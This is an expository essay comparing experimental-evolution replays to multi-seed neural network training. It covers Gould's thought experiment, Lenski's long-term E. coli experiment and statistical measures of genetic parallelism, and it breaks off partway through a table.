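# Experimental evolution replays as a model for multi-seed training studies

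## What it means to replay evolution or retrain a network

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment about the role of chance in evolution, known as replaying the tape of life. He imagined rewinding the history of life to some moment in the distant past, erasing everything that came after, and letting evolution run again to see whether the result looked like the original. Gould expected it would not, and doubted that even a million reruns would produce anything like *Homo sapiens*. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) quotes his regret that "we can't possibly perform the experiment" and reviews several dozen laboratory studies that do perform it on a small scale, mostly with microbes.

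Other biologists expected the reruns to look much alike. Zachary Blount recounts their case in *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017). The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, for example, has argued that natural selection repeatedly finds the same solutions, citing the many traits that separate lineages have evolved independently.

People who train neural networks face a similar question. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce different networks. They may get similar scores on a test but behave differently on other inputs. A researcher who has trained only one network cannot tell which of its properties any run would have produced and which arose by chance.

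### Gould's two experiments

Gould's main example came from the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in the Canadian Rockies that is roughly 508 million years old and preserves soft-bodied animals unusually well. Many of these animal forms later died out. One that persisted was *Pikaia*, an early chordate (the group that includes all vertebrates) and possibly an ancestor of humans. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) describes two explanations Gould considered for why some forms survived. The survivors may have been better adapted, in which case a rerun would produce the same survivors. Or the die-off may have been closer to a lottery among forms that were about equally well adapted, in which case a rerun might have left descendants of different forms.

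John Beatty, a philosopher of biology, noticed that Gould had described two different experiments under one name. In one, the tape restarts from identical conditions. In the other, someone slightly alters an early detail and watches history take a different course. In the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues that Gould meant the identical restart, because the altered version leaves the alteration itself unexplained. To learn whether *Pikaia* survived by luck, one has to rewind to a point before the die-off and let it happen again. Removing *Pikaia* by hand at the start would not test this. Blount and colleagues think that Gould's remarks, on balance, favor the altered version. Gould's book has passages that support both readings, and later researchers have built experiments on each.

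An outcome is contingent in the sense of unpredictability if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and in the sense of causal dependence if a different starting point would have led to a different outcome. Beatty's 2006 paper uses a marble at the bottom of a bowl as an example of an outcome without causal dependence. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position carries no trace of where it began. Whales, by contrast, have lost their legs but still carry a rudimentary pelvis from four-legged ancestors. Fish never had such ancestors. Beatty also combines the two senses, so that earlier states are necessary or nearly necessary for the outcome but don't guarantee it. In the broad sense that covers both, an outcome is contingent if it depends on chance events or earlier states that could have been different.

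The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers raises an objection to the identical restart in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. For a determinist, the experiment is trivial, since the same starting point under the same laws of nature must give the same history every time. He suggests that the experiment may avoid this objection if the world is not deterministic, if the restart differs from the original by amounts no observer could detect, or if the question is really about how likely the outcome would seem to someone watching. Microbiologists don't have to settle whether the world is deterministic. Blount and colleagues remark that some ultraviolet photon may well have caused a given mutation, but nobody can know that in advance or build it into a workable theory, so they treat the mutation as chance.

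### How a population evolves

Bacteria in a flask evolve because cells do not copy their DNA perfectly. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and it arises whether or not it helps the cell. A cell's full DNA is its genotype, and its observable traits, such as its size or what it can feed on, are its phenotype.

Natural selection is the systematic part of the process. Cells whose genotype suits the environment leave more descendants, so their share of the population grows. Experimenters usually express this advantage as fitness, the growth rate of an evolved strain relative to its ancestor when the two compete in the same flask. A fitness of 1.1 means the evolved strain grows ten per cent faster than the ancestor.

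Genetic drift is change in those shares through luck alone. In many experiments a researcher moves a small part of each culture to fresh broth every day, one per cent of it in the long-term *E. coli* experiment that Blount's article describes. Suppose an excellent mutation arises in a single cell just before the transfer. The odds are 99 to 1 that the cell stays behind. Drift can therefore destroy a beneficial mutation even in a large population, because every mutation is rare when it is new. (Recombination, which shuffles DNA between individuals, is another source of variation, but it matters less here, since most of the microbes in these experiments reproduce asexually.)

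The order in which mutations occur can matter because the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present, which is called epistasis. In an experiment summarized in a digest attached to Blount and colleagues' review, Beaumont and colleagues moved twelve populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* back and forth between shaken and still broth. In two of them, a new type appeared that switched rapidly between two colony forms. A single mutation produced the switching, but it was an advantage only in combination with earlier mutations. When the researchers put it into the ancestor, the ancestor also switched but grew less well. A population without those earlier mutations could have acquired the switching mutation many times and lost it every time.

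Biologists often picture evolution as movement on an adaptive landscape. The landscape is a map of every possible genotype, with genotypes that differ by one mutation next to each other. The height at each point is that genotype's fitness in a given environment, so the heights can change when the environment does. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, replicate populations should all reach that peak, given time. On a rugged landscape with many peaks, an early step can determine which peak a population climbs, and the population may get stuck on a low one.

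The fitness landscape picture has known faults. A real genotype can vary in far too many ways for any map to show. Blount and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning, because most of what biologists know about the shape of landscapes comes from the same experiments whose results the landscapes are supposed to explain. Korona and colleagues, for instance, grew a soil bacterium for 1,000 generations in shaken broth and on the surface of agar. The broth populations stayed very similar in fitness, while the agar populations increasingly diverged. A more rugged landscape on agar could explain this divergence, but the divergence is also the evidence that the landscape is more rugged.

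### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. It uses a measure of error called the loss, a single number that shows how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, usually averaged over the training examples.

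Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Writing w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step is

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∇L(w(old))

where ∇L is the gradient. Computing it over all the data at every step would cost too much, so in practice each step uses a small batch of examples. The batch gives only a rough estimate of the true slope. Each step also starts from wherever the last one ended, so the same batches in another order lead the weights along another route. This is how data order comes to affect the result.

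The initial weights are also a source of chance. If all the units in a layer began with identical weights, they would generally receive identical updates and remain copies of one another, so researchers start from random values. A random number generator determines both these values and the shuffled order of the data. The generator is a program that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed.

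Wagenmakers's determinist would be nearly right about networks, because running the same code with the same seed on the same machine produces the same network, apart from small rounding differences that arise when processors add numbers in a varying order. To get a replay that could turn out differently, the researcher has to change something on purpose. A new seed normally changes both the initial weights and the data order, but the two changes are worth separating. Changing only the data order comes close to Gould's identical restart, with chance entering during training. New initial weights change the starting point by much more than a slight alteration, and this change has no counterpart in bacterial populations founded from a single clone.

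A checkpoint is a saved state of the network during training, including the weights and whatever else the program needs to resume. It serves the same purpose as a frozen sample in experimental evolution. A branched run resumes from a checkpoint of the original training run, called the parent run, with new random choices. With the same random choices, it would repeat the rest of the parent run.

The loss has a landscape too, with one dimension for each weight, but training moves down into valleys while evolution climbs toward peaks. The resemblance to evolution is easy to overstate. A flask holds many millions of competing cells with different genotypes, whereas gradient descent moves one set of weights. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, while each gradient step follows a slope the computer has already calculated. Both processes are partly systematic and partly random,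 but the randomness enters at different points.

### Three designs for a replay

Blount and colleagues sort laboratory replays into three designs. The simplest and by far the most common is the parallel replay experiment, which runs identical starting populations side by side under the same conditions. How consistently the populations evolve the same trait can vary widely between experiments. Driscoll and Travisano selected ten populations of a single-celled yeast for settling quickly in liquid, and all ten evolved multicellular clusters by very similar means. Ratcliff and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten populations of a single-celled green alga, using a centrifuge to favour clusters, and only one became multicellular.

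An analytic replay experiment restarts one past run many times from several saved points to find out when a given outcome became more or less likely. This requires an archive, which microbiologists can keep because many microbes survive freezing. In the best-known example, the citrate experiments, researchers restarted an *E. coli* population to learn whether its very rare ability to feed on citrate had depended on earlier mutations.

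A historical difference experiment places lineages with different histories in the same new environment to test whether those histories still affect how they evolve. Bedhomme and colleagues took sixty lines of a plant virus that had adapted to various hosts, or to alternating pairs of hosts, and grew them all on tobacco. The lines ended up with similar traits, but their genomes still clearly reflected their earlier hosts. The different histories can also arise in the wild, as when researchers collect natural strains and let them evolve in a common laboratory medium.

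Blount and colleagues then surveyed 51 studies on 17 species, including viruses, bacteria, yeasts and fruit flies. Of these, 35 used parallel replays, 5 used analytic replays and 14 used historical differences, with three studies counted twice because they combined two designs. The parallel replay is so common partly because it is the default for any evolution experiment with replicates, whatever its purpose, while the analytic replay dates only from 2008. The reviewers chose studies for variety of design and organism and did not do a formal meta-analysis, so the proportions are not an estimate of how often history matters in evolution.

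For each study they also recorded whether history had affected the outcome, and quite often it had affected some aspects but not others. Fong and colleagues grew seven populations of *E. coli* on lactate and seven on glycerol, and found that growth was reproducible within each group but patterns of gene activity differed. In a two-phase experiment with the same species, Plucain and colleagues found, by contrast, that earlier conditions affected later growth and fitness but not which genes mutated. Repeatability is the degree to which replicates that start alike and are treated alike reach the same outcome. A claim of repeatability means little unless it specifies the level of description at which outcomes should match, because two populations can have the same fitness without sharing any mutations.

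Some conclusions about whether history matters rest on few replicates. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues selected three populations of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* for spreading across a plate, and all three evolved faster swarming through mutations in the same gene. Blount and colleagues record that history did not matter in this experiment. The shared gene would be an unlikely coincidence if mutations in many genes could have produced faster swarming, but an outcome with a 50% chance in each population would still appear in all three one time in eight. The same caution applies to a researcher who trains three networks and finds the same behaviour in each.

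The procedures in all three designs are easy to copy with networks. A researcher can train one recipe with several seeds, restart a parent run from several of its checkpoints, or take networks with different training histories and train them all on one new task. It is less clear that the results would mean the same thing as they do in microbes. For each design, we therefore need to know what it measures in a population of microbes and whether researchers can run it on networks in a way that measures the corresponding thing.

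## Twelve populations from one ancestor: the long-term E. coli experiment

The best-known parallel replay began in February 1988, when Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve flasks of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. He wanted to know how repeatable evolution is, whether improvement eventually stops, and how changes in observable traits relate to changes in DNA. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* (2023), Lenski recalls that he first planned to run it for 2,000 generations. His previous experiment had used almost the same procedure but lasted only 400 generations. He suspected that one or two mutations had taken over each population in that time, and he wanted the new populations to explore more of the fitness landscape.

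The experiment is still running. It moved with Lenski to Michigan State University in the early 1990s, and in 2022 it moved to the University of Texas at Austin under Jeffrey Barrick, his former postdoctoral researcher. It returned to Michigan State when Barrick took a professorship there, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the lab restarted the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025 and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. If the lab has not missed a day since the restart, the count was about 84,600 in early October 2026.

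### The daily transfer

Each day a researcher moves 0.1 mL from every flask into 9.9 mL of fresh medium, which dilutes the culture 100-fold. The cells grow until the glucose runs out and then wait for the next transfer. Each generation doubles the population, so g generations multiply it by 2^g. To return to its old size, the population has to grow 100-fold:

2^g = 100, so g = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64

Almost no cells die while they wait, so this is close to the true number of generations per day. Fox and Lenski (2015), in *From Here to Eternity*, count 500 generations for every 75 days, or 6⅔ a day.

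A flask of the ancestor holds about 500 million cells by the end of the day, and about 5 million of them go into the next flask. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, recommends transferring at least 1,000 to 10,000 cells each time to avoid genetic drift. With 5 million, drift has little effect on genotypes that are already common.

Lenski chose a medium in which glucose is the only nutrient that limits growth, and he kept its concentration very low, at 25 micrograms per millilitre. In a richer medium, dense cultures release more waste products, and some cells may start to live on what others release. A strain's fitness then depends on how common it is, and a single number no longer describes it. The low concentration was meant to keep fitness simple to measure. (The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron and which one population later began to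 use as food.)

### One founding strain and a neutral marker

To start the populations, Lenski spread cells of the ancestor on a plate and used a different colony for each flask. Every colony had grown from a single cell, so the populations had almost no genetic variation at the outset. The ancestor also lacks the usual means of exchanging DNA with other cells. If two populations later carry mutations in the same gene, they must therefore have acquired them independently. A few mutations arose shortly before the official start, as the colonies grew to millions of cells, but these too arose separately in each colony.

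Selection experiments with fruit flies usually begin instead with a base population that contains a lot of genetic variation. When replicates change in the same way, selection may simply have favoured variants that all of them had from the start. In Lenski's view, such a design "stacks the deck toward repeatable outcomes". Izutsu and Lenski (2022) later tested how long initial variation matters by growing *E. coli* in a new environment under four treatments with 18 populations each. One treatment started without variation, and the others started from mixtures of strains or of whole populations. The initial variation affected early evolution, but after 500 generations average fitness no longer differed between treatments. Starting from a single cell therefore seems to matter less for the fitness a population reaches than for what we can infer from a shared mutation.

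The twelve populations differ by design in one trait, the ability to feed on the sugar arabinose. The ancestor cannot use it, and before the experiment Lenski isolated a mutant that can. He confirmed that the two types are equally fit in the experiment's medium, which contains no arabinose, and founded six populations from each. On a special agar, the type that cannot use arabinose forms red colonies and the mutant forms white ones. Researchers alternate between the two types during the transfers, so if a few cells contaminate the next flask, colonies of the wrong colour will probably appear at the next check.

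This check cannot detect every mistake. In a 2023 post, Barrick describes how the lab in Austin accidentally swapped two flasks between 76,000 and 76,500 generations. Both populations were of the red type, so colour could not reveal the swap, and the lab discovered it only by sequencing DNA. The sequences also revealed a different species of bacterium in a third flask. The routine plates sample only 100 to 300 cells from a population of around 300 million, and the lab had overlooked the few slow-growing colonies that this species formed.

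### The frozen archive

The lab froze samples every 100 generations at first and every 500 later, adding glycerol to protect the cells from damage. If a population becomes contaminated, the lab can restart it from its last clean sample, as it did with the third flask. Restarted populations fall behind the others. By August 2024, one was 2,500 generations behind and another was 500 behind.

A thawed population does not resume exactly where it stopped, because freezing and thawing disturb the cells and some glycerol gets into the fresh medium and feeds them for a day or two. If someone knocks over a flask, the lab therefore uses the previous day's refrigerated cultures instead of frozen samples. It repeats the transfer for all twelve populations to keep them on the same schedule.

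The archive also lets researchers compare bacteria from different decades directly. They thaw all the samples together, including the ancestor, and never compare a thawed culture with a living one. They then grow the samples under the same conditions for at least one daily cycle, so that any remaining differences are likely to be inherited. Lenski's one regret about the archive is that the vials are labelled with serial numbers that identify neither the population nor the generation. The lab once sent Austin the wrong sample because one digit was off.

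### Fitness as a contest with the ancestor

To measure fitness, a researcher mixes an evolved population with the ancestor of the opposite colour in one flask and counts the colonies of each colour before and after a day of growth. If E₀ and E₁ are the numbers of evolved cells at the start and end, and A₀ and A₁ those of the ancestor, relative fitness is

w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀)

Suppose each type makes up half of the cells at the start, and the evolved type grows 150-fold while the ancestor grows 50-fold. The evolved type then makes up three quarters of the cells, and its fitness is ln 150 / ln 50, or about 1.28.

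Because both types share the flask, poorly cleaned glassware or a slightly warm incubator affects them equally. The result covers the whole daily cycle, including the delay before growth begins, but it does not measure how well a strain would do alone. *The stagnation paradox* corrects a common misreading on this point by noting that the evolved populations, when grown separately, yield fewer cells than the ancestor, although the cells are larger.

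Using the ancestor as a common standard assumes that the results of these contests are consistent with one another, which they may not be. In a yeast experiment by Paquin and Adams, an early evolved strain beat the ancestor and a later strain beat the early one, but the later strain lost to the ancestor. De Visser and Lenski looked for such reversals in one of the twelve *E. coli* populations. They competed samples from 21 points in its history against the ancestor and against strains from four intermediate points, and the results were consistent. Modern populations also outgrow the ancestor so quickly that few ancestral colonies remain to count, so researchers sometimes test late generations against a competitor from the middle of the experiment.

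### What evolved in the same way

Fitness has followed a very similar but not identical course in all twelve populations, according to The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Repeatability of Evolution*. Within a single population, the early gains came in steps. Lenski, in slides for a 2017 talk, credits this finding to Lenski and Travisano (1994) and attributes the steps to beneficial mutations of large effect sweeping through the population. Lenski and colleagues had estimated about 3.7 such sweeps per population from the fitness curves of the first 2,000 generations. Tenaillon and colleagues published genome sequences in 2016 that showed about 7.5 mutations per population over the same period. The two figures need not conflict, because several mutations can spread in one sweep and some may have no effect.

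Wiser and colleagues (2013) investigated whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They thawed samples from 41 points in the experiment's history and found no apparent upper limit, according to The Scientist's *Ever Evolving E. coli*. Fitness followed a power law, a curve that keeps rising but ever more slowly. Later in such a curve, each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by roughly the same factor. Carl Zimmer's *A Long Way Left Up Darwin's Mountain* (2013) reports the researchers' projection that the time a cell needs to divide would fall from 55 minutes to 23 over the next million years, or about 2.5 billion generations. At the time, the experiment had run for some 58,000 generations, so the projection covers more than 15 doublings of its length and implies growth about 6% faster with each doubling. No experiment could run long enough to test this projection, but McDonald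 notes that the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations.

Epistasis probably explains the slowdown. When researchers put the same beneficial mutation into two strains, it usually helps the less fit one more. This pattern, known as diminishing returns, may also help keep the twelve populations close in fitness, because a population that has fallen behind gains more from its next beneficial mutation. Similar fitness is therefore weak evidence that the underlying changes are similar.

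All twelve populations evolved much larger cells, and the Harvard Gazette reported at 59,000 generations that the bacteria had doubled in size. Lenski had expected smaller cells, because they have more surface for their volume and should absorb scarce food more easily. The bacteria also start growing sooner after a transfer than the ancestor, which took about an hour, according to Michigan State University. During the first 2,000 generations, this shorter delay and faster growth afterward accounted for almost all of the gain in fitness.

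### The same genes but different mutations

At 20,000 generations, Cooper and colleagues measured gene activity across the whole genome in two of the populations. Their activity patterns resembled each other more than either resembled the ancestor's. The researchers traced part of the change to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that influences the activity of many others. Putting the mutated gene into the ancestor made it fitter and reproduced many of the same changes in activity. The researchers also found *spoT* mutations in eight of the twelve populations. One of the two populations they first measured had no *spoT* mutation, so it must have reached a similar pattern through some other mutation.

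Three genes acquired mutations that took over in all twelve populations. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance if mutations fell evenly across the genome, which has more than 4,000 genes. If each population carried 100 mutations in random genes, a given gene would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being mutated in one population and about a 6 in 10²⁰ chance of being mutated in all twelve. Selection must have favoured changes in these three genes, unless they mutate enormously more often than the rest.

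However, the exact DNA changes differed in almost every case. Selection acts on what a mutation does to the cell, and many different changes within a gene can have much the same effect. Evolution therefore looks highly repeatable across the populations at the level of these genes, but hardly repeatable at the level of individual DNA letters.

Even an exact match does not prove that selection favoured a particular change. In 2024 Alexa Morton, who ran the daily transfers in Austin, found red colonies in a population that should have produced only white ones. According to her account on the experiment's news page, one colony in about a hundred was red at 80,000 generations, roughly half were red at 80,500, and all 54 were red at 80,767. Sequencing showed that the red cells were not contaminants, because they shared nearly all their mutations with the white ones. They had lost the ability to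 use arabinose through an exact reversal of the single-letter change that separated the two founding types, a reversal nobody had seen before in the experiment. Many other mutations could have disabled the same gene. This one brings no benefit in the flasks, so it probably spread because it arose in cells that also carried a beneficial mutation. The population has a faulty DNA-repair gene that makes this type of change more frequent, and the site itself may be unusually prone to mutation.

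The populations differ most in traits that selection in the flasks does not directly favour. After 2,000 generations, their performance varied at least ten times as much on maltose, a sugar made of two glucose units, as on glucose. Decades without antibiotics also typically made the bacteria more sensitive to them. Card and colleagues (2019) exposed some of the evolved strains to these drugs and found that how much resistance a strain could regain depended on which population it came from. A researcher who measured only growth on glucose would have found twelve very similar populations and missed most of this variation.

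### High mutation rates and coexisting lineages

The twelve populations started alike, but six became hypermutators, meaning their mutation rate rose far above the ancestor's. This can happen when a mutation damages the machinery that repairs DNA.

Most of the extra mutations are passengers, which do little or slight harm and spread only because they share a cell with a beneficial mutation. Lenski explains that they make it harder to find the mutations that matter. In populations with the ancestral mutation rate, a gene that mutates repeatedly is probably a target of selection, but Tenaillon and colleagues (2016) found that passengers obscure this pattern in the hypermutators. If a population carried 4,000 mutations scattered at random over 4,000 genes, about 63% of the genes would contain at least one. Two such populations would share many mutated genes even if selection had acted on none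 of them. A comparison of genomes across the twelve populations therefore has to treat the hypermutators separately, which leaves only six replicates with a clear signal.

The extra mutations speed up adaptation less than one might expect. In large asexual populations, different cells usually carry different beneficial mutations at the same time. These mutations cannot combine, so the lineages that carry them compete, and most of those lineages die out.

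Some lineages coexist instead of replacing one another. Studies have found signs of this in most of the populations for at least part of their history. One of these studies, Good and colleagues (2017), followed the populations through 60,000 generations. Lenski and his colleagues had assumed that each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct, and he had chosen the low-glucose medium partly to prevent lasting coexistence. Coexistence can last when each lineage has an advantage while it is rare, for example by feeding on something the other releases. The resulting differences in fitness are usually small compared with the total gain over the ancestor, so the long-term fitness curves remain usable. But a single cell from such a population represents only one of its lineages.

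Ascensao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the split would recur. They took communities of two coexisting lineages, isolated one lineage and let it evolve alone. It consistently split into two coexisting types again, and lineages from communities more than 30,000 generations apart did so in similar ways. The new type shared several growth traits with the one it replaced. The way the two types coexisted was less repeatable than the split, since the new pairs differed from the originals, for instance in how the cells survived after the food ran out.

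### What twelve replicates can show

The experiment has twelve populations because the incubators hold flasks in multiples of twelve. In *The Forever Experiment* by Darwin's Spectre, a colleague at Irvine recalls trying to persuade Lenski to use 30 to 50.

Twelve populations are enough to recognise an outcome that nearly always happens, but they give only a rough estimate of an outcome's probability. If we treat the populations as independent trials with the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 74% to 100% for larger cells, which evolved in all twelve. The interval is 35% to 90% for a mutation in *spoT*, which occurred in eight populations, and 0.2% to 38% for growth on citrate, which evolved in one. Rare outcomes may not appear at all, since an outcome with a 5% chance in each population has only a 46% chance of appearing at least once among twelve,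 compared with 92% among fifty.

More fitness assays make the estimate for each population more precise, but the number of independent histories is still twelve. Two studies from the experiment included more than a thousand assays each, which Lenski thinks would have been impossible with more elaborate equipment. Similarly, a researcher who trains three networks and evaluates them on a larger test set measures each network more precisely but still has only three training runs.

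Other researchers have used more populations for fewer generations. Tenaillon and colleagues adapted 115 populations of *E. coli* to high temperature for 2,000 generations, and Lang and colleagues evolved 1,000 populations of yeast for 1,000 generations. Lenski's experiment is about the same total size as the yeast experiment, since twelve populations over 82,000 generations add up to nearly a million generations. With a thousand populations, researchers can see how often each early mutation succeeds, but McDonald argues that an outcome like growth on citrate, which depended on a long series of earlier mutations, would be unlikely to evolve in a short experiment.

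Lenski says he would be tempted today to use 96-well plates and a robot for the transfers. His lab has sometimes had problems with plastic plates when measuring growth, so he would at least consider glass or glass-lined ones. He would also want to confirm that the plates could be shaken properly without cells splashing between wells.

Even a thousand flasks would share the same ancestor and medium. The ecologist Richard Levins argued that most models sacrifice one of generality, realism and precision to improve the other two. Lenski applies this idea to the long-term experiment, which sacrifices realism because its flasks contain no predators or other species and only one main food. He does not expect the particular mutations to recur elsewhere, but he thinks some broader patterns may, such as the way fitness rises over time. His lab has tested this in shorter experiments with other starting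 strains, temperatures or foods. These changes affected both how fast fitness rose and which mutations were responsible.

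## Counting how often replicate populations take the same genetic route

In Lenski's twelve populations, selection repeatedly favoured mutations in the same genes, but the exact DNA changes almost never matched. Biologists have several ways to quantify such results for comparison across experiments, and these can give very different figures for the same data.

### The chance that two populations match

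Suppose an evolving population can take any of n routes, where a route may be a single mutation or a series of them. If route i has probability qᵢ, two independent populations both take it with probability qᵢ². The probability that they take the same route, whichever one it is, is the sum of these squares:

P₂ = q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²

If three routes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two populations take the same route with probability P₂ = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. P₂ is lowest, at 1/n, when all n routes are equally likely. *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution* (Das and Krug, 2022) uses the reciprocal, 1/P₂, as an effective number of routes. Here it is about 2.2, so evolution is about as repeatable as it would be with two equally likely routes. For more than two populations, the exponent is the number of populations instead of 2, so three populations would all match with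 a probability of about 0.24.

An experimenter has to estimate the probability of each route from the number of replicates that took it. Summing the squares of the observed shares overestimates repeatability when replicates are few. If three populations take three different routes, each route has a share of one third and the squares add up to 0.33, although no two populations match. Counting matching pairs avoids this error and gives zero out of three. But the pairs are not independent, because ten populations form 45 pairs from only ten separate histories.

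If each population acquires several mutations, the squares add up to the expected number of mutations that two populations share, not a probability. *Love the one you're with* describes a virus experiment in which one mutation appeared in 53 of 68 wells. The chance of finding it in both of two randomly chosen wells is 0.78², or 0.61. The average chance across all 106 mutations that were not reversions is only 0.009, because most were rare. Multiplying 106 by 0.009 gives about one shared mutation per pair of wells. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong impression.

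### Orr's formula

Theory can predict these probabilities from the fitness advantages of the available mutations. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives the prediction from a simple model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. A new mutation with a small fitness advantage s spreads through the whole population, or "fixes", with a probability of about s. A mutation that raises fitness by 2% has about a 2% chance of fixing; otherwise, drift eliminates it. If all beneficial mutations arise equally often, the probability that a particular one fixes first is its advantage divided by the sum of all the advantages. Advantages of 6%, 3% and 1% would give the three probabilities in the example above.

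Biologists rarely know the advantage of every available mutation. Orr (2005), in *The Probability of Parallel Evolution*, showed that they may not need to. If n beneficial mutations are available, two populations will on average fix the same one with probability

P = 2/(n + 1)

With ten available mutations, this is about 18%, compared with 10% if all ten were equally likely to fix. The probability nearly doubles because the benefits are unequal. In an exponential distribution, where small benefits are common and large ones increasingly rare, the average of the squared benefits is twice the square of the average benefit. For large n, P₂ is therefore close to 2/n, and the exact value is 2/(n + 1).

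The formula assumes that both populations start from the same genotype in the same environment, that all beneficial mutations arise at the same rate, and that their advantages are small. It also assumes that beneficial mutations are so rare that each one fixes or disappears before the next begins to spread. Orr justifies the distribution of benefits with extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. A well-adapted organism already has a fitness near the top of the range, so the few fitter mutants come from the extreme tail. For many common distributions, including the normal, this tail is approximately exponential. The formula gives an average over many possible sets of mutations and covers only the first mutation to fix.

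Large bacterial populations violate Orr's assumption that mutations spread one at a time. Krug divides the time a beneficial mutation takes to fix by the time between successful mutations. The assumption holds only if this ratio is well below one, and Krug estimates it at about 2,000 for Lenski's experiment.

The exponential distribution is not universal either. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, Schenk, Szendro and colleagues (2012) measured the benefits of mutations that help *E. coli* resist the antibiotic cefotaxime. At high concentrations, they found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few mutations have benefits far above the rest. Das and Krug reanalysed the data for 48 of these mutations. At the lowest concentration, the effective number of mutations was close to half the actual number, as Orr's formula predicts. The effective number fell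 steadily as the concentration rose, so a few mutations accounted for a growing share of the expected outcomes.

When the distribution of benefits has a heavy tail, repeatability can stay high no matter how many mutations are available. If the share of mutations with a benefit above s falls in proportion to 1/s^α, the average P₂ falls more slowly than 1/n for α between 1 and 2. With α at 1.4, a tenfold increase in the number of mutations lowers the average by a factor of only about 2.5. For α below 1, the average levels off at about 1 − α, which is 50% if α is 0.5. But the average is a poor guide to any particular organism. Das and Krug show that P₂ varies widely between systems with the same distribution of benefits, because it depends on how far the best one or two mutations exceed the others. Repeatability measured with one antibiotic may therefore not carry over to a closely related one.

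### Overlap between lists of mutated genes

After a long experiment, each population has many mutations, and researchers often compare lists of mutated genes. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two populations each have 10 mutated genes and share 4 of them, the lists contain 16 different genes and the index is 4/16, or 0.25. For the same two populations, the share of each one's mutated genes that also mutated in the other is 4/10, or 40%.

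Chance alone would produce hardly any overlap in this example. If each population mutated 10 genes at random out of 4,000, the expected number of shared genes would be 10 × 10/4,000 = 0.025. The probability of sharing four or more would be about four in a billion.

The index depends on both the length of the lists and their agreement. If one population mutates 5 genes and another mutates 20, the index cannot exceed 5/20, even if all five genes are on the longer list. Populations with very high mutation rates, called hypermutators, are a particular problem. *Genomics of Adaptation during Experimental Evolution of the Opportunistic Pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports average Jaccard indices for pairs of evolved bacteria from the same environment and for pairs from different environments. The researchers left out hypermutators and strains in which they had found no single-letter changes.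 The average for different environments is a useful baseline, since mutations that help everywhere, or sites that mutate easily, should raise both averages.

### Genes with more mutations than their length predicts

A long gene will collect more mutations than a short one even if neither is under selection. Researchers therefore test whether a gene has more mutations than expected for its length. *Ploidy and recombination proficiency shape the evolutionary adaptation to constitutive DNA replication* does this for yeast by dividing the total number of mutations by the length of the coding genome, which gives an average rate λ per DNA letter. A gene of length N should then have λN mutations on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing n or more by chance.

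Suppose 400 mutations fall on 4 million letters, so that λ is 0.0001. A gene of 1,000 letters should have 0.1 mutations on average, and the probability of four or more is about 4 in a million. A gene of 10,000 letters should have one on average, and the probability of four or more is about 2%. Because the test covers thousands of genes, a 2% result is weak evidence. Among 4,000 genes of that length, about 76 would have four or more mutations by chance. The yeast researchers therefore corrected for multiple comparisons.

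A pooled count also doesn't show how the mutations are distributed among populations. Four mutations in one population are weaker evidence of repeatability than one mutation in each of four. *Predicting Parallelism and Quantifying Divergence in Microbial Evolution Experiments* compares the proportion of populations with at least one mutation in a gene to a prediction that accounts for each population's total number of mutations. If a gene normally receives one in every 4,000 mutations, a population with 20 mutations has a 0.5% chance of at least one in that gene, while a population with 2,000 has a 39% chance.

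A gene may also exceed its expected count because it mutates unusually often. One check is to compare mutations that alter a protein with synonymous ones, which change the DNA but not the protein. Selection usually has much less effect on synonymous mutations, so a surplus of protein-changing ones suggests that many of them were beneficial.

### 115 populations at high temperature

The measures become more informative with many replicates. *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues, 2012) describes 115 populations of *E. coli* kept for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, the highest temperature at which they could persist. The ancestor came from Lenski's experiment and had already spent 2,000 generations in the same kind of medium at 37°C, so heat was the main new challenge. At the end, the researchers measured the fitness of one clone from each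 population and sequenced its genome.

Fitness rose in every population, to an average of 1.42 times the ancestor's. One clone was a hypermutator with 73 mutations, and the researchers excluded it from the rest of the analysis. The other 114 had 1,258 mutations between them, or about 11 each. Protein-changing mutations were 5.75 times as common as synonymous ones, after adjusting for the number of places where each kind can occur. The researchers estimated that about 80% of both the protein-changing mutations and the mutations between genes were beneficial.

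They then calculated how much two clones had in common on average at four levels:

| Level | What counts as a match | Average share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | The same change in the DNA, leaving out synonymous changes | 2.6% |
| Gene | Any mutation in the same gene | 20.2% |
| Operon | Any mutation in the same group of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together | 24.5% |
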